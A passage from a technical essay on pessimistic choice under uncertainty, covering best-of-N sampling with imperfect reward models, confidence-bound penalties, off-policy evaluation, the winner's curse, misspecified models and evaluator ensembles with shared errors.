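| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The loss is lowest at about 66 draws, but a user can't work that out without knowing how rare the overrated answer is. Beyond 10,000 draws the loss levels off at 0.5, because the overrated answer is worth 0.5 however often it comes up. So the loss doesn't keep growing like √N in any one problem of this kind. The theorem gets that growth by constructing a new problem for each N.

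A pessimistic chooser could subtract σ/√p from each score to get a lower bound that holds for every answer at once. The good answer's score drops to 0.95 and the overrated one's to 0.29, so the chooser takes the good answer whenever it appears. Only the search part of the loss then remains, and it goes to zero as N grows.

Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss of best-of-N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

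C/N + √(Nσ²)

The first term comes from the search and the second from estimation. C measures coverage, and is large if the policy we are comparing against relies on answers that the language model rarely gives. In the example, C is 10 because the best policy always gives an answer that the model gives one time in ten.

If we choose N to balance the two terms, the loss shrinks in proportion to σ^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't do better than this in general. Cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore cut the loss by a factor of only 100.

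### The pessimistic alternative

Subtracting σ/√p from each score would be useless in practice, because a language model's answer may be hundreds of words long, and any exact wording is so improbable that the penalty would be enormous. Huang and colleagues instead apply pessimism to policies, where a policy π assigns each answer a probability. Their penalty b(π) is √(C(π)σ²), where C(π) is the coverage measure for π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under π is at most b(π).

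Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, looks for the policy with the highest value of

average score − β × (C(π) − 1)/2

where β sets the strength of the pessimism. The amount subtracted is β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far π departs from the language model's own behaviour. It's not obvious that this is a lower bound, but √(Cσ²) is never more than βC/2 + σ²/(2β). The expression is therefore a valid lower bound on the true average reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect the choice. The proof from the previous section then applies. If β = σ/√C, where C is the coverage measure for the comparison policy, the limit on the loss is 2√(Cσ²), which is 2b(x*) again.

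This limit shrinks in proportion to σ. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same samples and scores can guarantee a loss that is smaller by more than a constant factor.

To carry this out, the algorithm draws N answers and uses their scores to set a cutoff. It rejects every answer below the cutoff and accepts each answer above it with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A very rare answer stays fairly rare under this rule, however high its score. In the three-answer example, with β set as above and enough draws, the algorithm returns the good answer about 99.7% of the time and loses 0.002 on average.

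Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee holds for every larger N. Huang and colleagues note that performance may still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level.

### What happened with real reward models

Huang and colleagues then tested both methods on small open language models, using 8,192 draws per question. The table shows their results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to taking a single answer from the model, with a reported uncertainty of about 1 to 2 points.

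| Language model | Smallest reward model: best-of-N | Smallest: pessimistic | Largest reward model: best-of-N | Largest: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection for every language model, and pessimism recovered the loss. The gains were modest, and for the two Phi models they were within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N was ahead in all four cases, though only the lead for Mistral-7B was clearly more than noise.

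The scores for one of the maths problems suggest why. The largest reward model scored a correct answer above every wrong one. Drawing more answers can't hurt in such a case, so there is no loss for pessimism to prevent. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider the method too conservative in practice and return to subtracting a separate penalty from each answer's score.

The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best value of β, while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 draws. They say that the two methods perform about equally well when N is tuned too. On the other two sets of questions, many of the differences were not statistically significant.

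Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N will be nearly optimal on questions like these, where an answer is either right or wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) extends this to other kinds of questions by instead measuring success as how often the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the same language model. A rare answer can then do only limited damage, because at worst it loses a comparison. By this measure, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

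The result still gets worse if N, the number of answers drawn, is too large. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from a top-scoring fraction of the answers, and keeping that fraction fixed as N grows. In the three-answer example, the overrated answer makes up about 0.2% of the top tenth, whether the user draws ten thousand answers or a million.

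## How to build a lower bound that holds for every option

The guarantees so far need a lower bound that holds for every option at once, and a separate 95% bound for each option doesn't provide one.

Suppose twenty options have the same true value, and each has a lower bound that exceeds that value 5% of the time. The pessimistic chooser takes the option with the highest bound. Because the true values are equal, that bound is too high whenever any of the twenty is. If the errors are independent, this happens 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of the time.

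### Hoeffding penalties

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one option at a time. Suppose we estimate an option's true mean by averaging n independent observations between 0 and 1. The chance that the estimate is too high by more than b is at most exp(−2nb²), and the same limit holds for the chance that it is too low by more than b. So the estimate is off by more than b in either direction with probability at most 2 exp(−2nb²).

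To cover K options, we add up their chances of failure. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, a fact that statisticians call the union bound. The chance that any of the K estimates is off by more than b is therefore at most 2K exp(−2nb²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability we are willing to accept, and solving for b gives the formula from the 101-arm example:

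b = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

If the options have different numbers of observations, each one's penalty uses its own n. The union bound holds even if the options' errors aren't independent, but it makes the penalties larger than necessary when the errors are closely related, as with two policies that differ only for a handful of people.

The table gives the penalty for δ = 0.05.

| Observations per option | 1 option | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options | 1 million options |
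|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

The penalty grows slowly with the number of options, as in the 101-arm example, but halving it takes four times as much data.

### Variance-based penalties

With Hoeffding's inequality, two options with the same number of observations get the same penalty, even if one of them gives nearly the same reward every time.

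Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive a penalty that also depends on V, the variance of the observed rewards:

b = √(2V ln(2K/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2K/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no option's average exceeds its true mean by more than this. The variance term shrinks like 1/√n, as the Hoeffding penalty does, but the remainder shrinks like 1/n. Here are the two penalties for 100 options and δ = 0.05:

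| Observations per option | Hoeffding | Variance-based, half the rewards 0 and half 1 | Variance-based, standard deviation 0.1 | Variance-based, all rewards equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.204 | 0.399 | 0.236 | 0.195 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

With 100 observations, the variance-based penalty improves little on the Hoeffding penalty because its remainder is so large. With 10,000 observations and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is less than a third of the Hoeffding penalty.

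The remainder can't be left out. If a restaurant has five reviews and all of them give it a 5, the observed variance is zero, so the variance term alone would subtract nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the remainder for five reviews is 8.6, which makes the lower bound useless, as it should be with so few reviews. A restaurant with only 5s needs about 100 reviews to beat the other restaurant's bound of 4.65 by this formula, compared with 191 by Hoeffding's.

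Smaller penalties can also make the loss shrink faster as data accumulate. In an example from Maurer and Pontil, one option always yields 1/2, while the other yields 1 or 0 and averages slightly less. Suppose the gap is 1/(2√n), about one standard error. The greedy chooser picks the noisy option 16% of the time, so its average loss shrinks only like 1/√n. Because the steady option never varies, its penalty is just the remainder, and the limit on the pessimistic chooser's loss shrinks like 1/n. At 95% confidence with a large n, the pessimistic chooser picks the noisy option less than once in 10,000 tries.

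If the noisy option is the better one, the variance penalty does harm. Maurer and Pontil consider this case somewhat unnatural. They may be right about choosing among prediction rules, their subject, but investments with higher average returns often vary more.

They also simulated 500 options with between 10 and 500 observations of each. Subtracting 2.5 standard errors consistently gave slightly better choices than the greedy rule. A bound that holds for all 500 options with 95% confidence would subtract about 4.5 standard errors plus the remainder, so the penalty they tested was smaller than the theory requires.

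### Policies and logged decisions

So far each option has had its own observations, but a policy usually doesn't, because the data come from whatever policy was running when they were collected.

Suppose a website has randomly shown article A to 90% of its visitors and article B to the other 10%. To estimate what fraction of visitors would click if everyone saw B, we can count each click on B ten times and divide by the total number of visits. If B appeared in 1,000 of 10,000 visits and got 60 clicks, the estimate is 60 × 10 / 10,000 = 6%.

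*Inverse probability weighting* estimates a policy's value from logged records. For each record where the policy would have taken the logged action, we divide the reward by the old system's probability of taking that action. All other records count as zero. The estimate is unbiased because an action with probability e appears in a fraction e of the records, which cancels the weight of 1/e.

However, the weights can be very large. If B had appeared to only one visitor in 1,000, each click would count a thousand times. With 10,000 visits, one extra click would raise the estimate by ten percentage points. On the same log, a policy that often takes actions the old system rarely took will therefore have a much wider confidence interval than one that mostly sticks to the old system's usual actions.

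Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, build a penalty from these probabilities. For a policy π and T records, its main term is

V(π) = (1/T) × √(sum over records of 1/e)

where e is the probability that the old system would take π's action for the person in that record. If this probability is always c, then V(π) = 1/√(cT). The product cT is the number of records in which we expect the log to contain π's action, so it plays the part of n. With 10,000 visits, V is 0.011 for always showing A, 0.032 for always showing B, and 0.32 if B had appeared only once in every thousand visits.

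Two further terms in the penalty guard against an unlucky sample of records. Jin and colleagues then multiply by a factor β, which makes the bound hold for every policy at once. Because there may be infinitely many policies, β depends on the Natarajan dimension instead of ln K. The Natarajan dimension measures how flexibly the available policies can treat people differently.

Earlier guarantees for greedy methods required the old system to choose every action with at least some minimum probability for every kind of person. These guarantees got weaker as that minimum fell, and didn't hold if it was zero. Jin and colleagues show that the pessimistic loss is at most 2βV(π*), where π* is the best policy. This limit doesn't depend on how rarely the old system chose actions that π* doesn't take.

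This helps with logs from systems that learn while they collect data. Such a system shows a poor article less and less often, which makes the greedy guarantee useless. With a larger β, the pessimistic guarantee requires only that the system keep taking the best actions often enough.

Suppose the old system chose between A and B by tossing a coin, and we consider only policies that show B to visitors above some age and A to everyone else. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, β is about 57 and the limit on the loss is 1.6, even though no reward exceeds 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 3.5 million records. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose β by cross-validation, trying several values on one part of the data and comparing the resulting policies on another. A smaller β may give better policies but may make the lower bound invalid.

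Jin and colleagues' method also requires us to know the probability that the old system would choose each option. A company usually knows these probabilities for its own website, but a hospital doesn't know how likely a doctor was to prescribe something else. They leave the case of unknown probabilities open, because errors in estimating small probabilities have a large effect on the weights.

### Bounds on risk

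A doctor may prefer a treatment that works slightly less well on average if it has fewer terrible outcomes. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the method to goals that account for this kind of risk.

One method bounds the error in the whole distribution of rewards, not only in its average. For each policy π, it estimates the share of outcomes that would fall below each possible reward level. None of these shares is off by more than R(π), and this holds for all policies at once. Many measures of risk change by at most a fixed multiple L of such an error. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 10 for the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Subtracting L × R(π) from the estimated measure therefore gives a valid lower bound, and the usual proof limits the loss to 2L × R(π*).

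Wan and colleagues conclude that handling risk adds no statistical difficulty. This is true of the rate, since the limit still shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithms. But when L is 10, the limit is ten times larger, so the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many records.

The approach of Wan and colleagues has another advantage, even for someone who cares only about the average. If a policy would take an action that the old system would never have taken for some person in the log, Jin and colleagues give the policy an estimate of minus infinity, whereas Wan and colleagues add the share of such records to its penalty, R(π). A policy that does something new for 2% of patients has 0.02 added to its penalty, and can still win if it does well enough for the other 98%. However, the results of Wan and colleagues require known probabilities and cover only single decisions.

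### Penalties over many steps

Weighting whole sequences of decisions quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. A policy that matches the logged action half the time at each step will match it for twenty steps in a row in about one in a million sequences.

*Pessimistic value iteration*, the method in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, instead subtracts a penalty from the estimated value at each step, working backwards from the last one. Suppose a robot can go into the left room or the right room, where it takes one action and gets a reward. In the left room the estimated reward is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.05. In the right room the estimate is 1, from a single observation, and the penalty is 0.9. The lower bounds are therefore 0.55 for the left room and 0.10 for the right. If each choice of room carries a penalty of 0.02, the scores at the first step are 0.53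 for left and 0.08 for right, so the robot goes left, whereas a greedy robot would go right because the estimate there is higher.

More generally, the score of an action in a given situation is

estimated reward + estimated average of the next step's lower bound − Γ

The penalty Γ has to cover the combined error in the first two terms for every situation, action and step at once. The highest score in each situation then becomes the lower bound for that situation, and the calculation moves back one step.

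At the last step, subtracting Γ removes any overestimate. At the step before, the score uses a number that is no higher than the true future reward, and subtracting Γ removes any new overestimate. The same argument applies to every earlier step, so this gives a valid bound on the total reward.

We also need to know how far the bound can fall below the best possible total. At each step, the score of the best action is too low by at most 2Γ, plus any shortfall from the steps after it. Adding these up gives

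loss ≤ 2 × expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path

With ten steps and a Γ of 0.02 at each, the limit is 0.4, out of a total reward of up to 10. If the best policy reaches a poorly known situation with a Γ of 1 in 5% of cases, that adds 0.1 to the limit. Situations that the best policy never reaches don't add to it.

Variance-based penalties matter more for sequences of decisions than for single ones. The total reward over the remaining steps can range from 0 to H, where H is the number of steps, so a Hoeffding penalty is proportional to H at every step. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this overly pessimistic and replaces H with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next step's value. The variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, so these standard deviations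 can't all be large. For 100 steps with equal amounts of data, the main terms of the penalties add up to about a tenth of what they would if every step used the full range H.

The method above estimates a model of how each action leads from one situation to the next. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes pessimistic Q-learning, which subtracts penalties directly from the value estimates and doesn't need such a model.

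### Staying close to past behaviour

Many programs that learn from fixed data penalise a policy for behaving differently from the policy that produced the data, without explicitly measuring uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a cruder form of uncertainty penalty. They replace the uncertainty about each action with its largest possible value, so the penalty depends only on how much probability the policy shifts away from past behaviour. The penalty therefore treats every alternative as highly uncertain, even when the data contain plenty of information about it.

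Suppose the website has a log of ten million visits, again with A shown 90% of the time. A gets clicks from 5% of the visitors who see it, and B from 8%. B's Hoeffding penalty is about 0.0015, so a chooser who uses it will switch everyone to B. Now suppose the penalty is instead α times the share of visitors whose article changes. Moving a share m of visitors from A to B raises the estimated click rate by 0.03m and the penalty by αm. If α is above 0.03, the website will never change anything, however long the log grows. If α is 1, this is true whatever the click rates are, because no change can gain more than one click per visitor.

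So this kind of penalty may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues consider it strictly worse than a penalty based on uncertainty. They also reject the obvious fixes. Tuning α requires trying policies out, which a chooser with fixed data can't do. Shrinking α as data accumulate requires a measure of uncertainty to set the rate, and the chooser might as well use that measure directly.

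They still expected people to keep using it for neural networks, because in 2020 nobody could compute a better valid bound on a network's uncertainty. Disagreement among several networks is a common substitute, but it isn't guaranteed to give a valid bound.

The penalty that Huang and colleagues use for language models also grows as a policy departs from past behaviour, but it weakens as the reward model's error σ falls.

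### Confidence sets for linear models

Options often share features, so we can use data on one to learn about the others. In a linear model, the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. We can find a set of weight vectors that contains the true one with 95% probability, and take a policy's lower bound to be its lowest value under any vector in the set. If the set contains the true vector, the bound holds for every policy, so we do not need to correct for the number of policies.

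Li and colleagues compare sets of different shapes, including a ball and a box, after rescaling the features so that errors have the same typical size in every direction. With 100 features and normally distributed errors, a 95% box allows an error of about 3.5 standard errors in each weight. A 95% ball has a radius of about 11.2 standard errors, because small errors in 100 weights add up to a large total distance. But the ball also allows a single weight to be off by 11.2 standard errors, which almost never happens.

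If the best policy depends on one feature, the box therefore gives a penalty about three times smaller. If it depends equally on all the features, the ball's penalty is smaller by about the same factor, because the corners of the box are far from its centre. With 10,000 features, the box's penalty is 22 times smaller in the first case and only 4.5 times larger in the second. Li and colleagues recommend the box because its limit is never worse than the ball's if logarithmic factors are ignored.

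But the box depends on the choice of axes. Describing the same options by different combinations of the features can change the box's limit by a factor of up to √d, but doesn't change the ball's. When each feature is a label for one action in one situation, the axes are obvious, and using the box amounts to subtracting a separate penalty for each action.

Pessimistic value iteration also has a linear version, which allows for a different set of worst-case weights in every situation. Its penalties are larger, because an overestimate for one visitor can't offset an underestimate for another. But its guarantee holds for any mix of visitors, whereas Li and colleagues' method requires knowing the mix in advance.

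### Finding the policy with the highest bound

A good lower bound is of little use if nobody can find the policy that maximises it. Most learning programs work with a score that is a sum over records, but the penalties for logged data contain the square root of such a sum, which can't itself be written as a sum over records.

Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the square root with a straight line that touches it at the current policy and lies above it elsewhere. The score is then a sum over records, and an existing search program can find the decision tree that maximises it. They draw a new line at that policy and repeat, for up to about fifty rounds. Because the line is never below the penalty, no round can lower the score. The search may still stop at a policy that scores higher than similar policies but not the highest overall, so the result is an approximate maximiser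 with an unknown ε. They start from the greedy policy. Starting from a policy that the log covers well would ensure that the final score is at least as high as that policy's.

The method in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) needs only one round. It gives each action in each record an extra cost of β/e, where e is the old system's probability of taking that action. With β = 0.01, an action that the system took 90% of the time gets an extra cost of 0.011, and one that it took 1% of the time gets an extra cost of 1. Any standard program for learning from examples with costs can then find the best policy. Adding the same constant for every policy turns the total into a valid bound, much as in the method of Huang and colleagues.

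Wang and colleagues' simpler penalty gives a looser guarantee than the variance-based one. They compared the two on four classification datasets that they had turned into logged decisions, with 24 sets of conditions for each dataset. Their penalty reduced the chosen policy's loss by a median of 11.7% compared with no penalty, and did better than no penalty in 99.5% of conditions. The variance-based penalty achieved a median reduction of 19.1% where they could use it, but it took about ten times as long and didn't work with policies based on linear regression, which were sometimes the best ones. With each penalty in its best set-up, the simpler one did better in 26% of cases.

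## What happens when the lower bound is too high

A supposed lower bound can turn out to be above the true value, for instance because the chooser compared too many options or fitted the wrong model. To find the cost, let q again be an option whose lower bound is within ε of the highest. Earlier we split the loss into three brackets and dropped the last one, L(q) − f(q), because a valid bound makes it zero or negative. Now we have to keep it whenever it is positive:

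f(x*) − f(q) ≤ f(x*) − L(x*) + ε + max{0, L(q) − f(q)}

The new term is the amount by which the lower bound exceeds the chosen option's true value. Theorem 1 of Buckman and colleagues instead uses the largest such excess over all options, because nobody knows in advance which option will be chosen.

In the 101-arm example, the good arm is worth 0.5 and has a lower bound of 0.48, while each poor arm is worth 0.25 and has a lower bound below −1. Suppose a data-entry mistake records one poor arm's single observation, a 1, 10,000 times. The arm's penalty falls to 0.02 and its supposed lower bound rises to 0.98. The pessimistic chooser then takes this arm and loses 0.25, just as the greedy chooser did, even though the other hundred bounds are valid. The formula limits the loss to 0.75, which is the 0.02 by which the good arm's value exceeds its bound plus the 0.73 by which the poor arm's bound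 exceeds its value.

Underestimating a poor arm still does no harm, and some overestimates are harmless too. If a poor arm had a bound of 0.40, the bound would be 0.15 too high, but the arm would still lose to the good one. By the same formula, an option worth D less than the best can win only if its bound is too high by at least D − [f(x*) − L(x*)] − ε, which is 0.23 for the poor arms.

### A thousand worthless options

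Suppose a thousand options are all worth zero, and we have an independent estimate of each with a standard error of 1. An ordinary 95% lower bound for a single option is its estimate minus 1.64. About fifty of the thousand bounds will be above zero by chance, and the pessimistic chooser picks the option with the highest bound. The highest estimate averages 3.24, so that option's lower bound averages 1.6 and is almost certain to be above its true value of zero.

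Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a similar problem. When the candidates didn't really differ, ordinary 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in fewer than 1% of datasets. When the differences were large, they did so in 89%, because chance then had little effect on which candidate won.

We can repair the bounds by subtracting more. The largest of a thousand independent errors is below 3.88 in 95% of cases, so subtracting 3.88 from every estimate gives bounds that are all correct at once 95% of the time. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes this method. The winner's lower bound now averages −0.64. If the errors might be related in some unknown way, the union bound gives 3.89 instead.

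The full simultaneous penalty is larger than we need when only a few options are contenders. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) allocate most of the allowed error probability to options close to the top. With their "zoom correction", the penalty is nearly the full simultaneous one when many options are close, and falls to nearly the ordinary penalty for a single option when the winner is far ahead.

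The chooser who reported a lower bound of 1.6 made a false claim but lost nothing, because no option was worth more than zero. Correcting the bound doesn't change the choice, because it subtracts the same amount from every estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats estimating the winner's value accurately and keeping losses small as separate goals, and shows that the right correction depends on which goal the decision-maker has.

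Bounds that are too high cause a real loss if we add an option known to be worth exactly 1, such as the current policy. With ordinary bounds, the chooser picks a worthless option over it 98% of the time, so the average loss is 0.98. With the repaired bounds, this happens about once in 2,000 times. If the current policy were worth 3, the chooser would make this mistake only about once in 600 times, even with the ordinary bounds.

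Even a lower bound corrected for the number of candidates is too high more often when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate worth 4 and others worth zero, again with standard errors of 1, and applied this correction to their 90% intervals. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. A candidate worth zero needs a large positive error to win, and the same error makes its interval too high.

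### What the failure probability costs

With rewards between 0 and 1, a failure probability of δ adds at most δ to the limit on the average loss. In general it adds δR, where R is the gap between the best and worst options. For a company that could lose $100 million by choosing badly, a δ of 5% adds $5 million to the limit, and a δ of 0.1% adds $100,000.

Someone who chooses repeatedly can make δ smaller each time. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) does this for an optimistic rule, allowing each estimate to fail with probability 1/t² in round t. The failures then add at most about four extra tries of each poor arm, over any number of rounds.

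### Heavy-tailed errors

Making δ small adds little to the penalty only when extreme errors are very rare. The Hoeffding penalty grows only as √ln(1/δ) because the chance of a large error falls very quickly with its size. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of insurance claims or investment returns, this chance falls much more slowly, so the penalty must grow faster as δ shrinks.

Suppose we know only that the observations have a standard deviation of σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n observations is off by more than b with probability at most σ²/(nb²), so keeping this probability to at most δ requires a penalty of σ/√(nδ). Cutting δ by a factor of 100 makes the penalty ten times larger. A sharper analysis doesn't help much. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) notes that even the tightest possible interval around an ordinary average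 grows at this rate as δ shrinks.

The table gives penalties that cover all the options at once with 95% confidence, as multiples of σ/√n.

| Options | Light tails, ordinary average | Heavy tails, ordinary average | Heavy tails, median of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 141 | 44 |
| 1 million | 5.8 | 4,472 | 57 |

For the estimate in the last column, we split the observations into blocks, average each block, and take the median of these averages, so one extreme observation can spoil only one block. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the penalty for this estimate again grows with √ln(1/δ), though their constants are large. When the variance is infinite, a version of the method can still work, but the penalty shrinks more slowly as data is added. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, halving the penalty takes eight times as much data instead of four.

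All these penalties require a known limit on σ or a similar quantity, and the data may not reveal one. Suppose each trial of a risky option pays 1, except for the 0.7% of trials that lose 300. The option is worth −1.1 on average. The chance of seeing no loss in 1,000 trials is about one in 1,100, but with a thousand such options, there is a 59% chance that at least one shows no loss. That option's observed standard deviation is zero, so a chooser who subtracts 4.5 *observed* standard errors gives it a lower bound of 1. Choosing it over a safe option worth 0.5 leaves the chooser worse off by 1.6 on average.

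Maurer and Pontil's formula, described earlier, would subtract about 7 here because of its remainder term. That is enough to protect the chooser, but calculating it requires already knowing that a trial can lose 300. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) uses the same difficulty to prove limits on how narrow an interval can be. An event with probability 3/n is missing from about 5% of samples of size n, so a 95% interval must allow for the event's effect on the average even when the data don't include it.

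Searching harder for a high score can lead to worse choices. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a score as true value plus error and consider only options that score above a threshold. If value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, about half of a high score is true value. But if the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options then falls back to that of an option picked at random. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent of true quality.

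### A model that is wrong in the same way every time

The failures described so far come from chance, so more data would eventually expose them. More data doesn't help if the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no version of it fits the truth.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example, which we can think of as choosing a dose t between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited observations without noise, at doses chosen uniformly at random, and fits a straight line through the origin.

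The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.995 and fits the data very well, with a mean squared error of 0.0033, and it accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst chooses a dose of 1 and expects a benefit of 0.995. The true benefit at that dose is zero, so the analyst loses everything that the best dose would have given.

The usual checks don't catch this. The dose was random, so no hidden difference between patients distorts the results. If the analyst splits the data and fits a line to each half, the two lines are the same. A penalty based on the standard error of the slope doesn't help either, because that standard error is zero with unlimited data, so the "lower bound" at a dose of 1 is also 0.995. The line is badly wrong only for the top 1% of doses. These errors hardly affect its average accuracy, but the analyst chooses a dose in that 1%.

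A more flexible model can fail too. Many programs use *regularisation*, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero so that they depend less on noise. In a second construction by Bastani and colleagues, an agency can send each refugee to location A or B. The outcome depends only on a personal characteristic x, and on average it equals 10x in both places (the 10 is illustrative). Nearly everyone in the data went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x has an effect in general or only at B. Regularisation splits the coefficient equally between these two effects.

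For someone with x = −1, the true value is −10 at both A and B, but the model predicts −5 at A and −10 at B. The agency therefore sends everyone with a negative x to A. If x follows the standard bell curve, the model predicts an average gain of about 2, but the real gain is zero. A second model trained on new data has the same error. The bias would disappear with enough data if the share of people going to A were fixed, but in this construction that share shrinks as the sample grows, so the bias persists.

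Bastani and colleagues also found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement relied on a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the decision.

They then simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. Each person's chance of a job depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them, so no placement could raise overall employment. A method that Kirk Bansak and co-authors had published in 2018 still predicted a gain of around 60%.

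Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, returning to the real data, in which 33.7% of refugees had found work. Their original model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting, which uses only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, gave a gain of 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8). Combining the weighting with the model's predictions gave 9.6 points (interval −4.5 to 23.6). On a newer dataset, the model predicted 8.4 points and the weighting gave 4.3, again with a wide interval.

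The method can predict a large gain where none exists, but the gains it predicts on real data are probably not spurious in that way. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have made their model understate the differences between locations, and so understate the gain. But the intervals are too wide to rule out considerable exaggeration of the gain.

### Errors that several evaluators share

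Penalising disagreement among several models, the common substitute mentioned earlier, fails when they all make the same mistake.

Suppose two reward models score two answers. Answer A is worth 0.60 and gets scores of 0.62 and 0.58. Answer B is worth only 0.30, but both models add about 0.50 for its confident tone, so it gets 0.82 and 0.78. The two scores for each answer differ by 0.04. If we use the average minus this difference as the lower bound, A gets 0.56 and B gets 0.76, so we choose B, which is worth 0.30 less than A.

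Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem with a simple model. For a given question, evaluator j gives answer a the score

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is an offset that is the same for every answer, and e_j is an error that depends on the answer. The offsets can make all the scores too high, but they don't affect which answer wins. In one version, the error is c(a) + u_j(a), where c is shared by all the evaluators and u_j is peculiar to one of them. If these parts are independent and there are J evaluators, then

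variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, with the offsets set equal. The shared error c doesn't appear in it. Here are two panels with two evaluators each:

| | Similar evaluators | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of shared error | 1 | 0 |
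| Standard deviation of individual error | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average disagreement | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the average score's error | 1.01 | 0.71 |

The panel whose members disagree 25 times less makes larger errors. Adding evaluators would shrink only the individual part of the error, so even with a thousand similar evaluators, the panel's error would have a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose we draw K answers and keep the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors are light-tailed, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, plus the average offset. For normal errors, v is the variance of the average score's error. The winner's true quality is below that of the best of the K answers by at most 2√(2v ln K) on average. With 100 answers and zero offsets, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most 3.07 on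 average for the similar evaluators and 2.15 for the independent ones.

We can't tell how large the shared error is from the scores alone. Answer B could have received the same scores of 0.82 and 0.78 even if it were really worth 0.80 and neither model had added anything for tone. Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem is general, because we can add any amount to an answer's quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error without changing any score. To learn about the shared error, we need outside information about quality or an assumption about the errors.

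### Remedies and their limits

Testing the winner on fresh data, as the algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* does, protects against chance errors. In the example with a thousand worthless options, a second independent estimate of the winner averages zero, so an ordinary 95% lower bound based on it is too high only 5% of the time. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this works even if the analyst chose the winner by informal exploration, but there may be no data to set aside for the test if each option has only one observation.

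In the dose example, fitting another line to new data doesn't correct the error. The analyst has to use the new outcomes to test the chosen policy directly, as inverse probability weighting does, but this may leave very few usable records. If refugees had been equally likely to be sent to each of the 43 locations, only about 23 of every 1,000 would have gone where the algorithm would have sent them.

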